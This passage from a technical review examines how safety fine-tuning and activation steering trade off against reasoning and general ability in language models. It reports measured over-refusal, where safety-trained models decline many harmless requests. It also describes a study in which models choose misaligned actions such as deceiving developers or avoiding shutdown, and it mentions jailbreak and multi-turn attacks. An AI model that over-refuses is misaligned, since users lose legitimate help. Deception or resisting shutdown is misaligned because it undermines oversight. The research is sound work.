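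The reasoning training had itself made the model much less safe, raising the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. We would expect this from the gradient formula, because the dot product is the same in either order. If a safety step raises the general loss, a step for general ability taken from the same point raises the safety loss. But changed weights probably explain only part of the effect. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, switched reasoning on and off in four Qwen3 models without changing any weights. The share of unsafe answers was 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points higher with reasoning on, although the smallest difference could be due to chance.

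Huang and colleagues repeated the safety training on two other 32-billion-weight reasoning models, testing them on GPQA alone. With DirectRefusal, DeepSeek32B's score fell from 55.6% to 40.4% and its harmful answers from 50.7% to 6.3%. LIMO32B's score fell from 49.5% to 34.8% and its harmful answers from 29.5% to 1.2%. With SafeChain, DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point, but its harmful answers fell only to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, to 30.5%.

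Huang and colleagues concluded from these results that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but two datasets and one training method are too few to establish that. The SafeChain paper had reported that training on its data improved some reasoning scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, more cautiously recommends that developers measure safety and usefulness together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

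### Short thoughts and learned refusals

DirectRefusal contains 1,000 examples in which the model reasons for one sentence and stops. If training on them also shortens the model's reasoning on mathematics problems, it will guess at answers it could have worked out step by step. Shortened reasoning is therefore a plausible second cause of lower scores, alongside the gradual forgetting of skills that the safety data leave out.

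A follow-up from 2026 offers some evidence. It comes from a team that again included Huang, so it is not a fully independent check. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Yingsha Xie and colleagues trained the smaller s1.1-7B on three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each. They averaged its accuracy over GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro:

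| Safety dataset | Style of reasoning in the examples | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | One fixed sentence | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| R1-ACT | Fixed structure: understand the request, assess harm, respond | 57.8 | 21.1 |
| STAR-1 | Longer reasoning based on a written safety policy | 57.8 | 40.7 |

The largest loss on a single test came from DirectRefusal, which cut the MATH-500 score from 81.4% to 10.2%. The dataset with the freest and longest reasoning did the least damage, as SafeChain had in the earlier study. Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, the combination Huang and colleagues had used. Its GPQA score was 35.4%, the same as in the earlier study, but its MATH-500 score was 74.4%, compared with 48.8% before. The damage is reproducible, but its size evidently depends on details of the training or testing.

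Xie and colleagues attribute the capability loss to the difference between the safety examples and the model's own way of writing. They argue that training on unfamiliar text changes the weights more and shifts the model's reasoning away from what worked. As they increased the number of DirectRefusal examples used to train s1.1-7B from 100 to 600, its answers to mathematics problems became less like the original model's, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They then had the model rewrite the thoughts and refusals in its own words before training on them. This raised average accuracy after training on the full DirectRefusal set from 18.5% to 48.7%, and the model responded safely to 96.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 99.5% without the rewriting.

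The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because a model asked to rewrite a one-line thought may well make it both longer and more familiar. Xie and colleagues also cite evidence against the length explanation, a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning.

A third route is learned refusal, where the model may pick up the refusal phrase without learning when it applies. Before safety training, s1.1-7B answered all the harmless XSTest prompts. After DirectRefusal it answered only 49.8%, often declining the rest with the stock sentence from its training. Ten DirectRefusal examples were enough to lower the figure to 51.8%. After training on the full R1-ACT set, whose reasoning can also conclude that a request is harmless, the model answered 81.2%. When Xie and colleagues used ten R1-ACT examples, all harmful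 requests, it answered only 43.8%.

Some of the drop in reasoning test scores may therefore not reflect lost reasoning ability. After R1-ACT training, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten options. It may often have refused, run past the limit of 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), or failed to name an option. The reference model also scored low, at 28.7%, half the 57.4% of an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size. Xie and colleagues do not break down the wrong answers by cause, so their averages are better evidence of poor performance than of lost ability.

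The model may well retain much of the ability it seems to lose in safety fine-tuning. Training on ten DirectRefusal examples raised its average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, and ten examples are far too few to teach it what is dangerous. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. *EvalSafetyGap* describes a related "shallow alignment hypothesis", which holds that late training changes refusals and style more readily than knowledge and reasoning. The survey finds support for this hypothesis in some models but no proof that reasoning in general is unaffected.

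### Adding safety data during pretraining

Developers can also add safety data much earlier, while the model is still acquiring its general abilities. Tice and colleagues pretrained models on about 550 billion tokens. For one version, they added synthetic documents (about 1% of the total) in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well.

The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving a developer or avoiding shutdown. The model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without the added documents and 9% of the time with them. On scenarios that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the improvement survived later training. After every version had gone through the same fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% without the documents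 and 9% with them.

The model trained on the documents throughout pretraining lost an average of 4 points across seven capability benchmarks. Two other versions were trained on them only late in pretraining, one during roughly the last 10% and the other during the last 1%, and each lost 2 points.

Tice and colleagues describe MMLU and instruction following as largely unchanged. That is accurate for instruction following, where every version scored 61% or 62% on IFEval. But MMLU fell from 53% to 51% with documents throughout, and to 47% in both late versions. On a test of about 14,000 questions, a 6-point drop is far too large to be explained by the choice of questions. GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, fell from 35% to 30% with documents throughout but rose by 1 or 2 points in the late versions.

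These losses may have causes other than conflicting gradients. The web text in the experiment came from a collection tuned for good scores on several of the same benchmarks, so almost any addition might have lowered those scores. The order of the training data also changed, and each version had only one run. The experiment could not show a loss of long reasoning, the ability that suffered most in the DirectRefusal experiments, because its models had never learned it.

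### Where safety training cost little or nothing

A model may lose less capability when the safety data resembles the data it was trained on. Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's GPQA score by 1 point, compared with 7 for s1.1-32B and 8 for LIMO32B. DeepSeek32B had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, and a DeepSeek-R1 model had written the SafeChain reasoning, so Huang and colleagues suspect that the familiar style limited the loss. Results for STAR-1 also differ by model. Xie and colleagues found that it lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points, but Sun, Liu and colleagues found a loss of only 4 points for a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model. The two teams averaged different benchmarks, so these losses are not strictly comparable.

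The loss also depends on the training method. Sun, Liu and colleagues applied two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, to DeepSeek models of three sizes, rewarding safe responses. The models lost about 1 to 4 points on average across mathematics, code and knowledge. These losses were much smaller than those from DirectRefusal, perhaps because in reinforcement learning the model trains on answers it has written itself. But when Latif and colleagues used GRPO on the small reasoning model VibeThinker-3B, it lost 5 points on a 200-question mathematics test and did not become clearly safer.

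Even training on DirectRefusal can do little harm to reasoning. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used it to train three reasoning models in two ways. Changing all the weights freely made the models safer but damaged their reasoning, as before. A low-rank update, which confines the change in each group of weights to a few directions, made them about as safe and preserved most of their reasoning. One model improved, while others lost a little on programming or competition mathematics. Both versions learned from the same one-line examples, which is evidence that short thoughts alone don't explain the damage. Freedom to change the weights in many directions seems to matter more.

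Yet Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that low-rank updates did more damage than ordinary training. After two stages of safety training, their Qwen chat model scored 29.4% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, with low-rank updates and 51.9% with ordinary training. Low-rank updates may protect reasoning better than instruction following. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried their method on an instruction-following model with no reasoning training, the advantage disappeared. They argue that reasoning depends on so many directions in the weights that a low-rank update leaves most of it intact, whereas instruction following depends on fewer.

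A zero loss can also mean the training did not work. Xie and colleagues tried a memory-saving low-rank method on s1.1-7B with the original DirectRefusal examples. Average reasoning accuracy went from 57.8% to 58.0%, but the average safety score stayed at 38.3%. With the rewritten examples, the same method raised safety to 98.7% and reasoning to 59.2%, so the model became safer with no measured loss on those tests.

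Latif and colleagues came close to that with VibeThinker-3B, using only 30 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless. In each round they made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scored their answers, and moved the weights towards the copies that refused harmful requests while helping with harmless ones. A further term pulled the weights back towards their starting values. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. Accuracy on the 200-question mathematics test fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one question, but a test of that size cannot rule out a real loss of 2 or 3 points. The safety gain was modest compared with DirectRefusal's. They ran the training only once and did not test for over-refusal.

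Safety training can make a model refuse many more harmless requests while barely changing its benchmark scores. Sun, Liu and colleagues' own method, which includes mathematics and code in the safety training and corrects for conflicting gradients, changed average benchmark scores by between −0.7 and +1.5 points. But in a separate test on harmless prompts, refusals rose from 4.7% for the starting model to 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced refusals only to 22.3%.

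## Keeping general ability during safety training

To keep a model's general abilities, a developer can make the safety updates smaller, balance them with ordinary examples, confine them to a few directions, partly undo them afterwards, or remove the part of them that conflicts with general tasks. Making the updates smaller only requires lowering the learning rate, whereas removing the conflicting part requires new training code and more computing, so it makes sense to try the easier methods first.

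### A smaller learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on about 10,000 medical calculations and measured their general ability on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the models averaged 55.8% on the medical test and 38.1% on the general ones. At a fifth of that rate, their medical average was about 2 points lower, at 53.4%, and their general average was 31 points higher, at 69.2%.

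Their theory also gives a reason why slow training can't prevent all the damage. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task, the model's predictions of general text get worse by at most

$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the effective size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term. In practice, slow training reduces the error that comes from long steps, but the two gradients can still conflict.

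A low learning rate can also leave the model undertrained. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Galician. At the ordinary rate, the trained model won 89% of comparisons with the original (counting ties as half) but lost an average of 14.3 points across four general tests. At a small rate, it won 77.5% and lost only 0.7 points. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a case where the lower rate did more harm. After one pass through some reasoning data, Qwen3-14B-Base fell from 64.2% to 54.3% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, at the higher rate, and to 40.5% at a fifth of that rate. The model trained at the lower rate also learned less competition mathematics, so its training may have stopped partway through a change of style.

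A low learning rate is sometimes not enough to preserve general ability during safety training. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for direct preference optimization (DPO) on safety labels. Llama 3 8B still fell from 75.4% to 62.6% on the math benchmark GSM8K, while Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1 point.

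Lin and colleagues also suggest that developers who need a higher learning rate give less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, this raised the general average from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered medical accuracy by 1.7 points. But in safety training, the low-probability tokens may be the refusal itself, so giving them less weight could slow the safety gain.

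### Mixing in general data

Ouyang and colleagues reduced InstructGPT's capability losses by mixing pretraining text into RLHF. Developers can similarly add ordinary questions, paired with good answers, to safety fine-tuning data. Each update then combines gradients from both kinds of examples, and those from the ordinary examples counteract changes that would harm performance on ordinary tasks.

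In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) paired with safe answers. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the safety data alone reduced its harmful answers on the WildJailbreak test from 18.3% to 0.05%, but also reduced its MMLU score from 54.5% to 9.3%. Forgetting alone can't explain a score so far below the 25% expected from guessing. Mou and colleagues read the answers and found that models trained this way often refused harmless instructions.

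Mixing 12,000 general examples into the safety data raised the MMLU score to 63.4%, higher than before safety training. But the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak went back up to 15.3%, which undid most of the safety gain. On two other jailbreak tests, the model kept more of the gain, roughly 70% and 87%.

Mou and colleagues then varied the amount of general data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples. More general data preserved more ability but left the model less safe. The choice of dataset involved the same trade-off. A developer therefore has to search for a good mixture, and may have to search again whenever the safety data changes.

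Adding general data to safety training can also lower general ability. Sun and colleagues mixed 10,000 general examples into 10,000 safety examples for Qwen2.5-7B. The model scored 53.4% on IFEval, compared with 57.3% after training on safety data alone, and its GPQA score dropped from 34.2% to 23.6%. Its maker had already trained it to follow instructions, and the added answers may have been worse than the ones it learned from then. The general examples also increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes.

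### Low-rank updates (LoRA)

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The rank $r$ is the number of independent directions in which the correction can change the matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 correction to it has only 8,192.

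Safety training may need to change a model's weights in very few directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on refusals and got the best or nearly the best balance between safety and reasoning when they limited the update to each weight matrix to a single direction (rank 1). Updating only the middle 16 of the model's 48 layers worked almost as well as updating all of them. Ordinary training on the same data changed most layers in effectively 40 to 100 directions.

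They also analysed a simplified linear model to work out when LoRA should succeed. If safety needs $r_s$ directions and the old ability effectively uses $d$, then the damage to the old ability, as a share of forgetting it completely, is at most about

$$\frac{r-r_s}{d}.$$

Seven unnecessary directions could therefore remove up to 7% of an ability spread over 100 directions, but up to 70% of one that uses only 10. If reasoning is the more widely spread ability, as they argue, that would explain why LoRA protected reasoning but not instruction following.

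Mou and colleagues had more success with instruction-following models. LoRA training on the jailbreak data alone cut Llama's harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 18.3% to 0.45%, while lowering its scores by 1 point on MMLU and 0.2 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-7B's harmful answers fell from 40.1% to 7.8%, and its MMLU score also dropped by 1 point. Mistral 7B's MMLU score dropped by 3.5 points. After three rounds of safety training with new kinds of jailbreak, Llama's MMLU score was 53.7% with LoRA, compared with 44.7% when DPO updated all the weights.

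These results don't necessarily contradict the heavy LoRA losses that Sun and colleagues measured, because the two groups tested different skills. Mou and colleagues tested knowledge, mathematics, code and open-ended conversation, and did not use IFEval. In the supervised fine-tuning run by Sun and colleagues, Qwen's MMLU score was about the same with LoRA (71.5%) as with ordinary training (72.0%), but its IFEval score was 6 points lower. The gap was even wider in the Galician experiment, where LoRA lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points and the IFEval score by 45.6. LoRA is a good early choice because it needs few computing resources, but the developer must test whether the model still follows detailed instructions.

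### Averaging the weights

A developer who still has the weights from before safety training can blend them with the new ones:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + a\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

Setting $a = 0$ gives the original model, and $a = 1$ gives the safety-trained one. Trying several values requires no further training, only tests for each. Wise-FT, a 2022 version of this method, is now a standard baseline in studies of forgetting.

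Averaging usually recovers some general ability but loses some of what the model has just learned. When Sun and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-7B after supervised safety training, it recovered 63% of the loss on IFEval but erased 52% of the gain on StrongReject, which tests how well a model withstands harmful requests. In the medical experiment at the higher learning rate, Wise-FT raised the general average from 38.1% to 64.4% but lowered medical accuracy from 55.8% to 40.1%.

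Averaging does not guarantee even that exchange. On the Galician task, the averaged model lost 15.1 points of general ability, while the fully trained model lost 14.3. A blend of two working sets of weights can work less well than either, so the developer has to test the blend itself for both safety and capability.

### Removing the conflicting part of the gradient

Gradient projection changes the direction of each safety step so that it no longer raises the general loss. In the two-weight example, the safety gradient (−0.5, 1) conflicts with the general gradient (1, 0) only through the first weight. Removing that part leaves (0, 1), and with a learning rate of 0.1 the step becomes (0, −0.1). Its dot product with the general gradient is zero, so the general loss does not change to first order. The safety loss falls by 0.1 instead of 0.125, a fifth less than without projection.

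Orthogonal gradient projection, the method Sun and colleagues developed, does this for several general abilities at once:

1. Every few steps, compute one gradient on each of several small general datasets. The main experiments used two, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness.
2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, $u_1, \dots, u_m$, and discard any that nearly duplicate the others.
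3. At every training step, compute the safety gradient $g_s$ and subtract its component along each direction:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \sum_{j=1}^{m}(g_s\cdot u_j)\,u_j.$$

4. Update the weights with $\tilde g_s$ in place of $g_s$.

Sun and colleagues prove that, of all the directions that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order, the projected direction lowers the safety loss fastest. But projection removes helpful overlap as well as harmful overlap. If the safety gradient were (0.5, 1), the ordinary step would improve general ability, and projection would remove that improvement.

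The method worked best after two stages of safety training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.0% on IFEval with projection and 51.9% without it, so projection brought the score almost back to its level before safety training. Its StrongReject score was also slightly higher with projection, at 97.1% against 95.5%, but its MMLU score was 1.5 points lower. Llama 3.1 8B recovered a smaller share of its loss. Projection raised its IFEval score from 43.3% to 57.7%, still almost 10 points below its level before safety training, and lowered its StrongReject score from 99.9% to 94.5%.

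The paper's average makes the advantage of projection look broader than it is. Sun and colleagues average the relative changes on ten benchmarks, and on Qwen this "average gain" is 34.0% with ordinary training and 42.7% with projection. About 7.5 points of the difference come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on which the model scored 3.3% before training, 0.5% after ordinary training and 3.0% with projection. The IFEval results are better evidence for the method.

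### Null-space constrained policy optimization

Niu and colleagues protect the model's internal computations on ordinary text instead of its general gradients. A layer's weight matrix $W$ turns a set of input activations $K$ into outputs $V = WK$. If safety training adds a change $D$ for which $DK = 0$, then

$$(W+D)K = WK + DK = V,$$

and the layer gives the same outputs as before on those inputs. Changes that satisfy this condition lie in what Niu and colleagues call the null space of $K$. The method has three steps:

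1. Run the original model on 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks, and record the activations entering each weight matrix.
2. Find the directions these activations hardly use. The method computes the eigenvectors of $KK^{\mathsf T}$ and keeps those with eigenvalues of at most 0.0005. With these as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, the projection is $P = \hat U\hat U^{\mathsf T}$.
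3. During safety training, multiply every gradient by $P$ before updating the weights.

The safety training uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each harmful prompt, a classifier scores their safety, and training reinforces the answers that score above their group's average. GRPO normally penalises drift from the original model, but Niu and colleagues drop this penalty because it pulls the model back towards its less safe behaviour.

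They compared the method with eight others on seven safety and seven general benchmarks. The table gives some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench consist of harmful requests, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Version | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this safety training | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 74.8 | 24.1 |
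| DPO on safety labels | 18.3 | 40.9 | 80.7 | 74.3 | 26.1 |
| W-DOOR (refusal training plus unlearning of harmful answers) | 0.5 | 15.0 | 57.9 | 37.2 | 22.2 |
| BFPO (preferences for both helpfulness and safety) | 11.3 | 34.3 | 83.9 | 74.6 | 24.4 |
| Null-space method | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 | 24.1 |

Only the null-space method both made the model much safer and kept its mathematics scores. On Llama 3 8B, it cut harmful answers on HarmBench from 7.5% to 0.2%. Its largest capability loss on that model was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions.

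The eight rival methods used different training signals, so these comparisons can't show how much of the benefit came from projection. A separate experiment gives better evidence. GRPO without the drift penalty made the models safe but less capable, and restoring the penalty protected their abilities but gave up much of the safety. Projection made the models safe while protecting their abilities. On Llama, each step took only about 5% longer with projection than with GRPO without the penalty, and less time than with GRPO with the penalty.

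### What the guarantees leave out

Orthogonal gradient projection reliably limits changes in the general loss only when steps are small, because its guarantee is first-order. Suppose the general loss in the two-weight example is $\theta_1 + \theta_2^2$ and training starts at (0, 0). The general gradient there is (1, 0), so the projected step (0, −0.1) has no first-order effect, but it raises the general loss by 0.1² = 0.01. A step ten times as long raises the loss by 1, which is a hundred times as much.

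Many small steps can add up to the same damage if the protected directions are out of date. After the first step in this example, the general gradient is (1, −0.2), so the second weight now affects general ability too. When Sun and colleagues recomputed the directions every 5 steps in DPO, Qwen scored 3.4% on SimpleQA. When they computed them only once, it scored 1.5%, no better than without projection.

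The null-space equation holds for a change of any size. If every trained matrix satisfies it exactly, each layer passes unchanged activations to the next, and the model's output on the recorded text stays the same. In practice the equation holds only approximately, because the method also allows changes along directions the text uses slightly. Niu and colleagues separately prove that a projected step won't worsen the safety objective if the step is small enough.

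Neither method is guaranteed to preserve abilities missing from the reference data. After DPO, Qwen scored 1.9% on SimpleQA with only the helpfulness data as a reference and 3.2% with only the truthfulness data, but the truthfulness data alone led to worse results on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using both datasets gave good results on both tests. A developer who wants to preserve a model's ability in French translation or legal drafting therefore needs examples of that task in the reference set.

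Adding more reference data leaves fewer directions for safety training to use. As Niu and colleagues increased their sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, general ability improved but safety declined. The choice of examples also affects over-refusal. *SAVeR²* also corrects for conflicting gradients, but its model refused almost half of the harmless test prompts. Both the reference data and the tests should include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

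### Comparing the methods on one model

Sun and colleagues tested most of these remedies on Qwen2.5-7B with the same 10,000 safety examples and supervised fine-tuning, so their results are directly comparable. The table below omits the null-space method because it used different training and safety tests. It also omits a smaller learning rate because Sun and colleagues did not test that as a separate remedy.

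Scores are percentages, and higher is better in every column. Projection preserved instruction following best and lost only 3 points on StrongReject, but took about 60% more training time. Averaging came close to projection on IFEval and beat it on AdvGLUE, but lost half the safety gain. LoRA produced the safest model but the worst IFEval score. A sensible order for most developers is to lower the learning rate first, then try LoRA, and then turn to projection if a skill their users need still falls too far.

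| Method | Cost | StrongReject (safety) | MMLU | IFEval | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | None | 44.8 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 77.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 h 49 min | 90.5 | 72.0 | 57.3 | 69.5 |
| General data mixed in | 4 h 5 min | 70.4 | 69.9 | 53.4 | 75.4 |
| LoRA | Far fewer weights to train | 95.5 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 69.8 |
| Weight averaging | Ordinary fine-tuning, plus tests of each blend | 66.7 | 72.6 | 61.7 | 73.8 |
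| Orthogonal gradient projection | 2 h 56 min | 87.4 | 73.2 | 63.0 | 69.7 |

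## Choosing a steering strength

A developer can make steering milder or stronger by changing one number, the steering strength, whereas adjusting safety fine-tuning requires training the model again. This makes the trade-off between safety and capability easy to measure with steering. The developer runs the model at several strengths, plots the change in behaviour against the change in test scores, and picks a strength from the plot.

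### Building a steering vector

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a standard method, uses pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour of interest. Both texts in a pair might contain the same request, followed by a refusal in one and a helpful answer in the other. The developer runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the second set from the first. The steering vector is the average difference over all $N$ pairs:

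$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right).$$

Subtraction removes most of what the two texts in a pair share, such as their topic, and averaging cancels differences specific to one pair. Suppose a model has only two activations. In one pair they are (3, 2) for the refusal and (1, 1) for the helpful answer, and in another they are (5, 1) and (3, 2). The differences, (2, 1) and (2, −1), average to (2, 0). The vector points along the first activation because only that activation differs consistently between refusing and helping.

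*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used between 204 and 900 pairs for each of seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). A classifier can also supply the direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B had made a mistake and a user asked about it. The model answered each one both honestly and dishonestly, and the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's direction was almost the same as the average difference between the sets, but a classifier also provides a boundary between honest and dishonest activations, which makes selective steering possible.

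A third method uses a sparse autoencoder instead of pairs. The autoencoder is a separate network trained to break a model's activations into thousands or millions of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The developer has to find a feature that controls the right behaviour, and then steers the model by turning that feature up or down.

### Choosing the layer and the scale

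Each layer of a language model adds its results to the activations it receives, so a vector added at one layer carries through to all the later ones. Steering usually works best in the middle layers. Raj tried every layer at strengths of −1 and 1, then tested the nine layers around the best one more finely. The best layers were the 11th to 16th of 32 in two Llama models, depending on the behaviour, but the 17th to 19th of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. A developer therefore has to repeat the search for each new model.

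The strength itself has no standard unit. Doubling the length of the vector and halving the strength gives exactly the same push, and the same push matters less where the activations are larger. Raj therefore also reports the relative strength,

$$\eta = \frac{|s|\,\lVert v\rVert}{r},$$

where $s$ is the steering strength, $\lVert v\rVert$ the length of the vector and $r$ the typical length of the activations at that layer. With a vector of length 4 and activations of length 40, a strength of 2 gives $\eta = 0.2$, so the push is a fifth as long as the activations. Few papers report this figure. Without it, a strength of 5 in one paper may be a gentler push than 1.5 in another.

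### Why a larger push does more damage

Later layers use the same activations for everything else the model is doing. Suppose one of them picks out information for arithmetic by taking the dot product of the activations with a direction $w$. After steering, it gets

$$w\cdot h' = w\cdot h + s\,(w\cdot v).$$

The error grows in proportion to the strength unless $w$ and $v$ are perpendicular, in which case it is zero. If $w\cdot v$ is 0.05, a strength of 2 shifts the result by 0.1 and a strength of 10 shifts it by 0.5. A small shift changes only the answers that were nearly tied, while a large one changes many more.

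Rescaling adds to the damage. Most current models bring their activations to a standard size before each layer uses them, so a long added vector leaves less room for everything else. If the vector is perpendicular to the original activations, the original part shrinks to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\eta^2}}$$

of its former size. That is 98% at a relative strength of 0.2, 71% at 1 and 32% at 3. The first small push costs almost nothing, but the cost then rises quickly. In Raj's experiments, settings with a higher relative strength generally predicted ordinary text less well (a rank correlation of 0.82).

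### The first sweeps

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. The researchers varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. For all 29 features, accuracy held up best between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range, in some cases until the model was unusable. The researchers sampled ten answers per question, which made their accuracy estimates too noisy to rule out a small loss inside the range.

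Steering inside this "sweet spot" could still have unexpected effects. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed answers about immigration more than a feature for immigration did. The text that activates a feature therefore does not reliably predict what steering with it will do.

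In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) asked Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. They then held each candidate feature at a high value and chose the one that most reliably increased refusals of other harmful requests. The table compares two values of that feature with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. The refusal rates are for WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. All figures are percentages.

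| Setting | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Raising the steering strength from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful prompts by only 5 points but lowered scores by another 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. Few developers would accept that tradeoff, and they would not know about it without testing both values. Steering made the model worse at answering safe questions unrelated to refusal. Over-refusal cannot explain the lower scores, because the model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions.

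The system prompt had little effect on either benchmark. It also protected slightly better than steering did against Crescendo, an attack that works up to a harmful request over several turns. The attack succeeded 56% of the time with no defence, 33% with the feature held at 12 and 29% with the prompt. Steering is therefore worth comparing with a good prompt before adopting it.

### Choosing a strength within a loss budget

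Both 2024 experiments found the useful range by inspecting curves. Raj turned the choice into a rule and tested whether it held up on new questions. The experiment used four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and steered each behaviour in both directions, giving 56 combinations. The procedure for each was:

1. Build the vector from one set of examples and choose the layer using a second set, looking only at behaviour.
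2. At that layer, run the model at nine strengths from −2 to 2. Measure the change in behaviour and the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag, with about 1,500 questions from each.
3. For each strength and benchmark, calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy and take its lower end, $L_k(s)$.
4. Set a loss budget $\varepsilon$ and reject every strength for which any benchmark might have lost more than that. The remaining strengths satisfy

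$$\min_k L_k(s) \ge -\varepsilon.$$

5. Of these, choose the strength with the largest effect on behaviour in the intended direction. If no other strength qualifies, the answer is zero, meaning no steering.
6. Fix the choice and test it on new questions, with no further adjustment.

Using the lower end of the interval makes the rule conservative. Suppose the budget is 3 points and a steering strength lowers MMLU by 2 points, with an interval of −3.4 to −0.6 for the change. The rule rejects this strength because the true loss could be more than 3 points.

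Raj counted a choice as successful if the new questions confirmed the change in behaviour and the interval for every benchmark again stayed within the budget.

| Loss budget | Combinations with some steering | Successful on new questions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The effect on behaviour carried over to new questions. Steering shifted the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 points on the questions used to choose the strength and 12.4 points on the new ones. At the strictest limit, which allowed a 1-point loss of capability, most of the failures came from losing too much capability. Of the 24 combinations with some steering, 23 kept their effect on behaviour but only 9 stayed within the limit.

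Some of those failures may occur because the tests are too small. If steering changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse, the net loss is zero. But the standard error is about 0.5 points, so the confidence interval includes losses of up to about 1 point, and the strength would barely pass or fail under a 1-point budget. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many questions, so a developer with that budget needs much larger tests. The final check also needs a fresh set of questions, because the selection rule favours strong settings that only just pass, and some of those pass by luck the first time.

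### Losses outside the chosen tests

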